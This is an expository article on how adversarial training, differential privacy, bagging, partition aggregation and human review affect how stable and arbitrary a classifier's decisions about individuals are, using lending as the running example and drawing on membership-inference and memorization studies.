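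Black and Fredrikson offer a similar explanation. Adversarial training penalizes inconsistent predictions in every direction within ε of an example, which may make the boundary more sensitive to each example.

However, many of the affected people were not close to the removed example. In a demonstration, Black and Fredrikson trained a network on 100 random points in a plane with random labels and then removed one. The boundary stayed much the same near that point but moved considerably elsewhere. The woman and the man in the Adult example also had little in common. A wider region around each example could explain why removing someone changes decisions about people like him, but not why it changes decisions about people who are very different.

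These distant changes may come from the training process as a whole. Removing an example shortens the list that the computer shuffles, which usually changes the batches even with the same seed, so every later update to the weights can differ. When Black and Fredrikson kept all the data and tried 100 different seeds with ordinary training, they found about as many changed decisions as with the removals. The seeds changed more decisions on German Credit and Fashion-MNIST and fewer on Adult and Seizure. LUF may therefore measure both the influence of the person removed and how strongly training reacts to any disturbance. A changed decision is equally arbitrary in both cases, but limiting the influence of individual examples would solve only part of the problem.

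### Membership inference

Privacy research provides separate evidence about the influence of single examples. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a successful attack reveals that a person was once a patient there. The attack works only if the model behaves differently on a record because it was trained on it, so its success gives some indication of how much each record affects the model.

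Song and colleagues used simple attacks that classify a record as a member of the training set when the model's confidence on the record, or on an adversarially altered copy of it, is high enough. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their CIFAR-10 attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary network and 75.7% against a network trained with PGD.

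Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, objected that attacks like these tend to miss the records that affect the model most. Such records are often unusual, so the model is not very confident about them even after training. They used a stronger attack called LiRA, which compares the model's confidence about a record with that of similar models that did and did not train on it. For each training method, they trained 128 networks on random halves of 60,000 images, so that each image was in the training data of 64 networks. LiRA fits one bell curve to the confidence of the networks that trained on the image and another to the confidence of those that didn't, then checks which curve better matches the confidence of the network under attack.

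They reported the share of members that LiRA identifies when it wrongly labels only 0.1% of non-members as members. This measure can reveal a large difference between attacks with similar overall accuracy. Against ordinary CIFAR-100 networks, a simple attack based on the loss had an overall accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 80.3% for LiRA. But at the 0.1% error rate, the simple attack identified 0.14% of members, while LiRA identified 25.7%.

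The table shows the results of both studies. For Song and colleagues, it gives the more successful of their two attacks in each case.

| Study | Data | Measure | Ordinary | PGD | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yale faces | Attack accuracy | 55.9% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| Song and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | Attack accuracy | 57.1% | 64.5% | 58.8% |
| Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Attack accuracy | 57.4% | 75.7% | 67.1% |
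| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Members identified | 8.2% | 23.8% | 17.9% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Members identified | 34.2% | 68.6% | 60.2% |

The difference has the same sign in all ten comparisons, and PGD always reveals more than TRADES. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues' best attack was also right more often against PGD networks trained at a larger radius, with an accuracy of 66.5% at 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. When they trained on adversarial versions of only half the images, its accuracy at 8/255 was 67.2%.

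Certified training gave more mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, the attacks were at most 52.7% accurate against networks with certified robustness, compared with 57.1% for ordinary training. Song and colleagues attribute this to poor fit, since these networks classified fewer than 90% of their own training images correctly. They then trained certified networks on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% for ordinary training to 78.5% at a radius of 0.75/255, then fell to 72.7% at 1.5/255, where the network again fitted its training data less well. So a larger radius seems to increase an example's influence only while the network can fit the larger region around it.

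Li and colleagues found that making a network more robust does not always expose more about its training data. One method they compared, adversarial weight perturbation, trains a network to withstand small changes to its weights as well as to its inputs. Adding it to PGD reduced the share of members LiRA identified from 23.8% to 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.6% to 39.9% on CIFAR-100, and slightly raised test accuracy. Since retraining changes a network's weights, this method might also make decisions more stable, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often predictions changed.

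They also tested training with Gaussian noise, the part of randomized smoothing that Black and Fredrikson left out. It had almost no effect. LiRA identified 8.3% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.2% for ordinary training. But Li and colleagues chose the noise level to keep accuracy high, and the network's 92.6% test accuracy suggests that the noise was much weaker than smoothing needs to certify a useful radius.

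*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) gives reason to treat these figures with caution. It argues that earlier studies overstated LiRA's effectiveness, because the attack's advantage mostly disappears when developers take standard measures against overfitting. LiRA's scores are still useful for ranking records by risk, so the comparison between ordinary and adversarial training is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

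Evidence from attacks that try to reconstruct training data, such as a recognizable face, is less consistent. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the privacy of training data to a model's reliance on non-robust features, which suggests that robust models should reveal more. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) notes that adversarially trained models leak far less than this relationship would predict. Reconstruction is also less relevant to the bank's problem than membership inference, because it depends on what a model reveals about a record's contents, not on whether the record changes anyone's prediction.

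### Memorization

Membership inference measures influence indirectly. A more direct measure is the memorization score, which compares the probability that a model classifies a training example correctly with and without that example in the training data:

mem(i) = Pr[h_S(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[h_S∖i(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

A score near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it trained on that example. According to *DeMem* (2024), which proposes a way to reduce memorization in adversarial training, examples with high scores tend to be unusual or difficult.

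If a person is in the training data, the removals that LUF considers include that of her own record, so her LUF can't be lower than her memorization score. A method that raises memorization scores therefore raises this lower limit for past customers. The limit doesn't apply to a new applicant, whose record isn't in the training data.

Li and colleagues estimated memorization scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that they were generally higher under PGD than under ordinary training. Song and colleagues had earlier run a smaller test on CIFAR-10. They removed ten images at a time, one from each class, retrained the network and measured how much its confidence about those ten images changed. Over six rounds, or 60 images, the PGD network's confidence changed more than the ordinary network's. Both tests measured how removing examples affected predictions for those same examples, whereas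 most of the people affected in the LUF study were not the person removed.

Other experiments show how much adversarially trained networks can memorize. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the training images random labels, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing each one. They found that networks are large enough to memorize even adversarial versions of the images, although some training methods failed to do so. TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy on random labels, while PGD training did not converge because its gradients varied too much, according to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024). Dong and colleagues also linked memorization to robust overfitting.

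With correct labels, PGD networks memorize many unusual images and gain little robustness from it. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) examined the CIFAR-100 images with memorization scores above 0.15, which make up 40% of the dataset. Two networks classified nearly all of these training images correctly. Under attack, one still classified about 80% of them correctly and the other about 100%. But this robustness hardly carried over to unusual images that the networks had not seen. If credit models behave this way, a past customer with an unusual record would determine the decisions in a region around that record without making decisions about similar new applicants more robust.

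Memorization does not explain all of the LUF results, though. A network that had memorized many of its training examples should classify them more accurately than new ones. The PGD network on Adult was no more accurate on its training data than on new data, but it had the highest LUF of any network on that dataset. Perhaps it was more accurate on its training data only under attack, a comparison Black and Fredrikson did not report, or perhaps something other than memorization made its predictions unstable.

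### Weaknesses of the leave-one-out study

Black and Fredrikson used smaller batches for adversarial training than for ordinary training on two datasets. According to their appendix, the batch sizes were 4 and 32 on German Credit, and 32 and 128 on Adult. Smaller batches mean more updates, each based on fewer people, which could by itself make the result depend more on individual examples. On Seizure, where the appendix gives a batch size of 128 for all models, PGD did not increase LUF but TRADES did, so batch size can't account for the whole effect.

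The radii were also large. Black and Fredrikson looked for the smallest distance between two examples of different classes and used it as the radius. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists, but only for a radius of at most half that distance. At the full distance, the regions around the two closest examples overlap, and no model can give both of them the correct class throughout. Removing one example could then let the model classify the other's whole region correctly, and change the decisions for people in between.

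Where the smallest distance was zero, they chose a radius smaller than the distance between the two points in 99% of the pairs from different classes. The remaining 1% can still create many conflicts. In a dataset with 10,000 customers who repaid and 5,000 who defaulted, each customer who repaid would have an average of 50 defaulters within the radius.

On German Credit, the radius was 1.0 in the ℓ∞ norm with every feature standardized, so an attacker could simultaneously change a person's age, the size of the loan and its length by a full standard deviation each. A bank that wanted to guard against typing errors or changes of a few dollars in income would choose a much smaller radius, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training increases the influence of individual examples less when the radius is smaller. The LUF study did not vary the radius, so it can't show whether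 adversarial training would still make decisions less stable at the radii a bank might want.

The networks were small, with one to three hidden layers on the three non-image datasets. The robust results come from one main configuration per dataset, although Black and Fredrikson varied the architecture and the seed for ordinary training. A deeper network raised LUF on Adult by nearly ten percentage points, about as much as TRADES did. Because ordinary networks differed that much, the increase from adversarial training could easily be larger or smaller in another network.

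A limited search for work published up to October 2026 found no replication of the robust-training results. The closest later paper found, *Data as a Lever* (2025), studies predictive multiplicity by comparing neighbouring datasets. This is related to LUF, but the paper does not repeat the experiment. The finding that adversarial training makes decisions about people more dependent on single training examples therefore rests on one study, which used two datasets of personal and financial records and one of brain recordings. The privacy research makes the finding more plausible, but all the privacy experiments whose numerical results are given here used images.

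## The case for stabilizing decisions directly

Black and Fredrikson found that a method can protect a decision from changes to the applicant's record while making it more sensitive to changes in the training data. A third position is that input stability and training stability are therefore separate goals that need separate methods. On this view, a bank that wants its decisions to depend less on who else was in the data, or on the random seed, should act on the training process. It can limit how much one record influences the model, average many models, certify decisions against changes to the training set, or send unstable cases to a person.

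The studies of these direct methods described below did not include adversarially trained models, so they show how much the methods achieve but not how they compare with adversarial training on the same records.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy requires a training process to produce nearly the same distribution of models whether or not any one person's record is in the data. It is meant to protect people against membership inference, and in doing so it limits the influence that LUF measures.

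In the definition used by Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, a randomized training process T is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set A of possible models,

Pr[T(S) is in A] ≤ e^ε_DP · Pr[T(S′) is in A] + δ.

Here ε_DP is the privacy parameter, which is unrelated to the perturbation radius. Smaller values mean stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance, often 0.00001 or zero.

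A limit on LUF follows in a few steps. Let S′ be the training set without example i, and let A contain every model that approves a particular applicant. Write p for her probability of approval when the bank trains on S, and q for her probability when it trains on S′. Then p ≤ e^ε_DP · q + δ, and subtracting q from both sides gives p − q ≤ (e^ε_DP − 1)q + δ. Since q is at most 1, the difference is at most e^ε_DP − 1 + δ. The argument also works with S and S′ exchanged, for any class and any removed example, so

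LUF ≤ e^ε_DP − 1 + δ.

With δ = 0 and ε_DP = 0.1, the limit is about 0.105, so adding or removing any one past customer changes the applicant's chance of approval by at most 10.5 percentage points. Above ε_DP ≈ 0.69, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the change.

This version is looser than it needs to be, because the definition also restricts her probability of refusal. Using both restrictions gives

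LUF ≤ (e^ε_DP − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε_DP + 1),

which is 0.05 at ε_DP = 0.1, 0.46 at 1 and 0.85 at 2.5. Neither version assumes anything about the applicant or about how far retraining moves the model near her record, which Hamman and colleagues' theorem had to assume. The guarantee also weakens gradually as more examples change. With δ = 0, removing ten examples at ε_DP = 0.1 has the same limit as removing one at ε_DP = 1.

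### How privacy noise makes runs disagree

The limit on LUF applies to her probability of approval, not to the decision itself, and a differentially private process has to be random. The simplest kind, output perturbation, trains a model in the ordinary way and then adds Gaussian noise to its weights. A noise level of

σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε_DP

is enough, where C is the furthest that changing one training example can move the weights. Kulynych and colleagues show that for a logistic regression with weights w, the share of runs that approve an applicant with record x is then Φ(w·x / (‖x‖σ)).

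The applicant with record (1, 1) has a score of 1 under weights of 2 and −1, so the bank would approve her every time it retrained without noise on the same data. The table shows what happens if the bank adds noise with C = 0.2 and δ = 0.00001.

| ε_DP | Noise level σ | Highest possible LUF | Runs that approve her | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 77% | 36% |
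| 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.24 | 64% | 46% |

Stronger privacy roughly halves how much any past customer can affect her chances, but it also brings her decision closer to a coin toss. Fixing the seed would only make her outcome depend on that seed, and the privacy guarantee would no longer hold, because it requires random noise.

Kulynych and colleagues measured the effect on real records. For each dataset and privacy level, they trained 5,000 logistic regressions on the same data with objective perturbation, which adds the noise to the function that training minimizes. Without the noise, this function has a single best solution, so all the runs would agree. The table gives the average share of pairs of runs that disagreed about a person. The published figures are twice as large because they use a scale on which predictions made by coin toss score 1. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random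 positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | AUC, ε_DP = 2.5 | AUC, ε_DP = 0.5 | Disagreement, ε_DP = 2.5 | Disagreement, ε_DP = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 84.6% | 75.6% | 12.5% | 31% |
| Dermatology | 82.7% | 62.2% | 35% | 48% |
| Contraceptive choice | 68.5% | 57.5% | 18.5% | 45% |
| Credit card approval | 62.4% | 52.2% | 46.5% | 50% |

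The credit result is weak evidence about lending models that a bank would use, because the models tested were barely better than guessing. They were trained on only 489 applications, and one record among millions usually changes a model's weights much less, so a large lender would need less noise for the same level of privacy.

Averages also hide large differences between people. One 56-year-old patient in the mammography data had a malignant tumour. About 84% of the models classified it correctly at ε_DP = 2.5, but only 58% did at 0.5. In the contraception data, predictions were less consistent for people aged 16 to 30 than for those aged 30 to 40.

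The noise in private training makes models less accurate, and less accurate models can disagree more often. In tests on artificial data, Kulynych and colleagues found that this loss of accuracy did not fully explain the disagreement. Even among models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, some people got different answers from about 40% of pairs of models. A more accurate private method would therefore not necessarily give more consistent decisions.

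They also argued that the randomness can't be defended as fair in the way that a lottery between equally qualified job applicants is, because the bank draws the noise once, during training, and then applies the same fixed model to everyone. An applicant who loses out because of that draw has no separate chance.

Differential privacy is therefore the right tool if the objection is that a stranger's record influenced the decision, but it increases variation between runs. If the objection is that the decision could easily have gone the other way, the bank needs a method that reduces that variation.

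### Bagging

Averaging is the most direct way to reduce that variation. In bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, the bank draws several bootstrap samples from its training set, trains a model on each and averages their predictions or takes a vote. Suppose 80% of the models trained this way would approve an applicant. Two single models would then disagree about her 32% of the time. Two majority votes, each taken over five independently trained models, would disagree only 11% of the time. Voting can't help an applicant whom exactly half the models would approve, however many models vote.

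Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, tested bagging on nine chemistry benchmarks, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. For each benchmark, they trained ten small networks, each on a different bootstrap sample of the training set, and compared all 45 pairs. On average, the two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, but they predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

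They then compared bagging with three methods that average over a model's weights but keep the training data fixed. Deep ensembles average the predictions of networks trained on the same data from different seeds. The dropout method averages repeated predictions from one network with dropout still active. Weight averaging combines one network's weights from different points in training. The table shows the change in disagreement, in percentage points, for some of the methods, with five models in each ensemble.

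| Predicted property | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Bagging | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver toxicity | 16.8% | +1.1 | +0.2 | −8.4 | −2.7 |
| Mutagenicity | 15.2% | +1.8 | −0.5 | −7.2 | −8.3 |
| Passage into the brain | 8.5% | +0.6 | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.0 |
| Thermal stability of porous materials | 21.8% | −1.6 | −4.6 | −10.5 | −14.1 |

Bagging reduced disagreement by 40% to 54% on every benchmark without lowering accuracy, but it took five times as much computation. The effect of the three fixed-data methods on disagreement ranged from a 22.3% reduction to a 12.5% increase.

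Twin-bootstrap is Prastalo and Jablonka's own method. It trains two networks together, each on its own bootstrap sample, and adds a penalty when they disagree:

loss of A + loss of B + λ · D(f_A(x), f_B(x))

The penalty D is a symmetric version of the divergence in TRADES, but it compares two models' predictions for the same record, so it penalizes sensitivity to the training sample instead of the input. Twin-bootstrap reduced disagreement by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. However, the weight λ that suited the small networks lowered accuracy by 26 points on an image task with a pretrained network, and Prastalo and Jablonka had to choose a much smaller value.

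The experiment probably overstates the benefit of bagging. Each single network or deep ensemble was trained on one bootstrap sample, which contains about 63% of the training examples. Each bagged ensemble was trained on five samples from the same pool, which together contain about 99% of them. Two bagged ensembles therefore had almost the same training data, and some of their agreement comes from that overlap. If a bank retrained on a new set of customers, bagging would probably still help, but perhaps by less than it did here.

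None of the benchmarks concern people. On the three most imbalanced ones, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common class. This could still matter for lending, because defaults are usually the rarer outcome in loan data.

Collecting more data did not reliably reduce disagreement. On one benchmark, disagreement was 18.2% with 200 training molecules and 16.1% with 968, and it rose and fell in between.

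### Averaging over seeds and selective ensembles

Ensembles trained on the same data had more favourable results on medical images. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports on 1,500 networks for reading scans, X-rays and pictures of blood cells. Within each group of 50, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

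The study then formed ensembles that give a diagnosis only if every member agrees and otherwise abstain. On abdominal scans, two single networks gave the same answer for 93% to 96% of images, depending on the type of network. Two ensembles of ten networks gave the same answer for 96% to 98% of the images that the first ensemble diagnosed. The paper describes the ensemble figures as conservative because they count an abstention by the second ensemble as a disagreement.

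Breast ultrasound was the exception. Stability fell by about two points for two of the four network types, though two points is only about three of the 156 test images.

The paper recommends training every ensemble member on the full dataset instead of on bootstrap samples, partly because rare conditions have few examples to spare. The chemistry result seems to favor the opposite because the two studies varied different things. The medical study changed only the seed, and averaging over seeds reduces the variation this causes. It doesn't reduce the variation caused by changing the training sample, as the chemistry study did. A bank concerned about both kinds of variation should average over both seeds and training samples, which bagging does if each model also gets its own seed.

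More accurate networks were also more consistent. When a larger network raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed.

Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson proposed selective ensembles, which replace the strict rule that every member must agree with a statistical test of whether the vote is too close. The test resembles Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, but the votes come from separately trained models instead of noisy copies of the input. With ten models, a bank could require at least nine matching votes, because if each model were equally likely to vote either way, nine or more would agree only about 2% of the time.

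Such a rule makes contradictory answers rare, but chance still affects who gets an answer. Under the nine-vote rule, the applicant whom 80% of models would approve would get immediate approval from about 38% of ten-model ensembles, and nearly all the others would abstain. Retraining could therefore easily change her immediate approval to a wait, though almost never to a refusal.

Abstention can also conflict with differential privacy. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a measure of disagreement computed from private training data can reveal something about those data, and so can a decision to abstain based on that measure. They leave open whether a bank can abstain on this basis without breaking the privacy guarantee.

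### Certificates against changes to the training data

Averaging makes a decision less likely to change but guarantees nothing about a particular person. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes how to get such a guarantee by applying randomized smoothing to the training set instead of the applicant's record. The method treats training a model and then classifying the applicant as a single function whose input includes the training data, and it adds noise to that data.

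The method Rosenfeld demonstrated protects against an attacker who changes the recorded outcomes of training examples. To use it, a bank would flip each past customer's outcome with some probability q below one half, train a model on the altered data, repeat this many times and take the models' majority decision.

This gives a certificate because changing one customer's true record from "repaid" to "defaulted" makes any particular set of noisy outcomes at most (1 − q)/q times as likely as before. At q = 0.4 this factor is 1.5. If 90% of the noisy models approve the applicant, the 10% that refuse can grow to at most 15% after one changed outcome, 34% after three and 51% after four, so no three changes can reverse her approval. At q = 0.3 the factor is 2.33, and the same 90% vote is guaranteed to survive only one change. This limit has the same form as the one in differential privacy, with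 (1 − q)/q in place of e^ε_DP. A more exact calculation may certify more changes.

Training thousands of networks for each certificate would be impractical, so Rosenfeld uses a fixed network to turn each record into a list of features and fits a least-squares model to them. An applicant's score is then a weighted sum of the past customers' outcomes, with weights that depend only on the features. A formula can therefore bound the vote without random sampling, so the certificate has no sampling error.

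On MNIST pictures of the digits 1 and 7, the method certified 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 4% of the training labels. An ordinary network did worse than guessing at that level. Adding more label noise lowered accuracy on unaltered data, but accuracy then fell more slowly as the attacker changed more labels. The certificate covers only changed labels, so it doesn't limit LUF, which concerns people missing from the training data.

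Partition aggregation also covers the case where a person is missing from the training data. The bank divides its past customers into separate groups, trains one model on each group and has the models vote. Each customer is in only one group, so removing or altering one record can change at most one vote. In ordinary bagging, each customer is in about 63% of the bootstrap samples.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 to approve an applicant. If any nine customers' records change, at most nine votes change, so she is still approved by at least 26 to 24. Ten changes could produce a tie. Any applicant on whom at least 27 of the 50 models agree has an LUF of zero.

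The guarantee requires the bank to assign customers to groups by a fixed rule, such as the last digits of an account number, so that removing one customer doesn't move the others. The bank also has to fix the random seed for each group, because otherwise models whose data had not changed could still change their votes. If altering a record moves it to a different group, the change affects two models, so the same vote would withstand only four such changes.

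Accuracy falls because each of the 50 models is trained on only 2% of the data. German Credit's 1,000 applicants would leave 20 for each model, far too few to predict defaults well. A lender with a million past customers would have 20,000 per model and might lose little accuracy. Using fewer groups makes each model more accurate but weakens the certificate, since a vote of five models can withstand two changes at most. A bank can measure the loss in accuracy in advance by comparing the vote with a single model trained on all the data.

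Both kinds of certificate cover a small number of changed examples. Neither would hold for a bank that adds and drops thousands of records at once when it retrains each year.

### Sending unstable cases to people

When a decision remains unstable, the bank can pass it to a loan officer. To do this well, it needs to know which cases to pass on. Banerjee and colleagues propose a score for an ensemble of M models, f₁ to f_M, with S random points v₁ to v_S close to the applicant's record:

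c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average over k and j of |f_k(x) − f_k(vⱼ)|

Here f̄(x) is the ensemble's average probability of approval. The first term is its distance from the threshold, and the second is the average amount by which each model's prediction changes near the record. If the score is below a chosen cutoff, the case goes to a reviewer.

Two applicants with the same average probability can get different scores, as with Hamman and colleagues' single-model measure. If both average 0.8, but predictions change by 0.05 near the first applicant and by 0.2 near the second, the first scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, only the second case goes to a loan officer.

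A theorem supports the score, but only under strong assumptions. It concerns applicants who would score at least β if the bank could average over every model of about the same accuracy. All those models must give predictions for the applicant within some distance a of their average, and none may change too steeply near the record. Then the probability that an ensemble's score is at least β − t is no less than

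1 − 2exp(−Mt²/8a²)

minus two further terms, which are small if the models are nearly flat around the record. For 30 models with a = 0.1 and t = 0.1, this is about 95%. In their experiments, Banerjee and colleagues used t = 0.01. At that value, 30 models give no guarantee at all unless every good model's prediction is within about 0.02 of the average. The theorem is also silent about applicants who don't meet its conditions, and those are the ones for whom the bank most needs an answer. Banerjee and colleagues themselves call the bound conservative and rely on experiments to show that the score is useful.

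Their main example is a language task in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. They trained 100 models with different seeds and measured the share of errors that the system failed to send for review. It missed about 40% of errors with a single model, 25% with an ensemble of three and 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models.

The full ensemble was wrong in about 17% of cases, and the rule for choosing the threshold allowed up to 32% of cases to be sent to reviewers. Reviewing a random 32% would have missed about 68% of the errors, so the score is clearly informative, but the workload is heavy. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, most small ensembles gave high scores to nearly all the people that 100 models had rated as consistent. The models in all these tests differed only in their seeds, so the results don't show how well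 the score would identify decisions that depend on the training sample.

A bank that can't train an ensemble could retrain its model once on a new bootstrap sample and see which predictions change. In Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry data, reviewing the 30% of cases that looked least stable after one extra training run covered 48% to 83% of the disagreement between runs. With ten runs, it covered 58% to 100%. Measuring an individual's instability precisely takes many more runs. Kulynych and colleagues calculate that 5,000 are enough to estimate, to within four percentage points with 95% confidence, how often two models disagree about one person. But the same runs can be used for everyone, and their formula gives a margin of about seven points for 10,000 people at once.

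None of these methods can detect an error that all the models share. In the medical study, the models consistently misclassified some X-rays, so the ensembles agreed on the wrong diagnosis and did not abstain. A lender's models could likewise all refuse a creditworthy applicant because the past data misrepresent people like her. The refusal would be stable, so the system would never send her case to a loan officer.

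Stability can even make an error harder to escape. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose argument Kulynych and colleagues discuss, worry about competing institutions whose systems all reach the same decisions, because someone rejected by one is then rejected by all. If lenders' models differ arbitrarily, a refused applicant may succeed elsewhere. This supports variety between lenders more strongly than it supports letting one lender's answer depend on its random seed. The argument hardly applies in medicine, because patients need the same correct diagnosis wherever they go.

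Review also moves the decision to someone else without by itself making it less arbitrary. Banerjee and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, but loan officers make mistakes, and two of them may disagree about the same file, particularly since they receive the cases that were hardest for the models. To know whether review has made decisions more stable, a bank would have to have several officers judge some of the same files and count how often their answers differ.

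## Does robust training increase variance across training sets?

When an ordinary neural network trains for longer, its accuracy on new data usually keeps improving or levels off. Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on new data while it still rises on the training data. This suggests that the network relies increasingly on the particular examples in its training set. If so, a bank that trained such a network on a different sample of past customers might make different decisions about the same applicants.

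### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a radius of 8/255. They reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. Robust error on the test images dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

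The same thing happened on other image collections. In the table, SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and radius | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the point in training when its robust error was lowest. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% robust error that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They also tried larger networks, gentler changes in the learning rate, penalties on large weights and several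 ways of altering the training images, but none did significantly better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

The lowest errors in the table slightly understate the true error, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training. A bank would have to make that choice using a separate set of past customers.

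These curves show only how many errors a network makes. Two networks could overfit equally badly and still make the same errors, so robust overfitting alone doesn't show that retraining changes many decisions.

### From overfitting to stability

The theoretical link between overfitting and retraining is uniform stability. A training process A is uniformly stable at level s if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and for any case z,

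E[ h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z) ] ≤ s.

Here A(S) is the model trained on S, h is the loss, and E averages over the random choices made in training. The definition resembles leave-one-out unfairness (LUF), but it replaces an example instead of removing it, covers every possible training set, and measures loss instead of the probability of a class.

If a process is uniformly stable at level s, its expected generalization gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data, is at most s. To see why, suppose the bank trains a model, then replaces one past customer in the training data with a new one from the same population and retrains. The new customer is in the new model's training data but not the old one's. On average, her loss under the old model minus her loss under the new one equals the generalization gap, and uniform stability limits this difference to s.

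A large gap between a network's robustness on training images and on new ones is evidence of instability. Suppose a network withstands attacks on 95% of its training images but only 49% of new ones. Adding an image to the training set then raises the network's chance of withstanding an attack on that image by an average of 46 percentage points.

However, the gap, like the memorization score, captures only how an example affects the model's loss on that example. It doesn't measure how much one customer's record affects decisions about other people. A small gap therefore doesn't guarantee training stability, as Black and Fredrikson's PGD network on Adult showed.

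### Why the worst-case loss is less stable

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training is less stable because its loss isn't smooth. A loss is smooth if a small change in the weights changes its gradient only slightly.

Their argument extends a proof for ordinary training by Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer. Suppose two models are trained on sets of n records that differ in only one record. Both start from the same weights and process one record at a time in the same order. If the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), a small enough step on a shared record can't increase the distance between their weights. The distance can grow only when the differing record comes up, in about one step in n. That step adds at most 2Lα, where α is the step size and L limits how fast the loss changes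 with the weights. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2Lα/n per step.

In adversarial training, the models can also diverge because of records that are in both training sets, since the worst attack on a record depends on the model. Suppose a model has one weight w, and an applicant who should be approved has a single feature equal to 1. At ε = 0.3, the attack lowers her feature to 0.7 if w is just above zero and raises it to 1.3 if w is just below zero. With the logistic loss, the gradients are about −0.35 and −0.65, so two almost identical models make quite different updates.

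Two attacks on the same record can be at most 2ε apart. If L_z limits how fast the gradient changes as the record changes, the two models' gradients can differ by up to 2L_zε, however similar the models are. Each step may therefore add another 2L_zεα to the distance between them. Adding up all the steps and converting distance into loss gives

generalization gap ≤ L · (2L_zε + 2L/n) · Σ αₜ,

where αₜ is the step size at step t. The term with ε doesn't contain n, so it doesn't shrink as the training set grows. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to the known bound for ordinary training.

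With L = L_z = 1, a radius of 8/255 and 50,000 training examples, the ε term is about 0.063 and the other term is 0.00004, so the ε term is about 1,570 times as large. Collecting ten times as much data would reduce their sum by less than 0.1%.

These constants are illustrative, and the formula gives an upper limit on the change in loss, not the rate at which decisions change. Suppose the bank makes one pass through the 50,000 examples with steps of 0.01. The limit is then 0.02 for ordinary training and about 31 for adversarial training. An applicant with a 90% probability of approval has a logistic loss of about 0.11 for the class "approve", and the bank refuses her once that loss exceeds 0.69. The limit for ordinary training would keep her average loss far below 0.69, while the limit for adversarial training rules out almost nothing, though her loss may not move that far.

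### How tight the bounds are

Xiao and colleagues also constructed a case in which instability of this kind does occur. Writing η for the largest jump in the gradient, which is at most 2L_zε in adversarial training, they found a loss and two neighbouring training sets for which the models' weights end up at least on the order of

ηα√T + LαT/n

apart after T steps of size α. No proof that uses only their assumptions could therefore remove the extra term. But the loss in this example is an artificial function, not the loss of an adversarially trained network, and two networks with very different weights can still make the same decisions. The lower bound also grows with √T, while the upper bound grows with T, so the theory leaves a wide range for long training runs.

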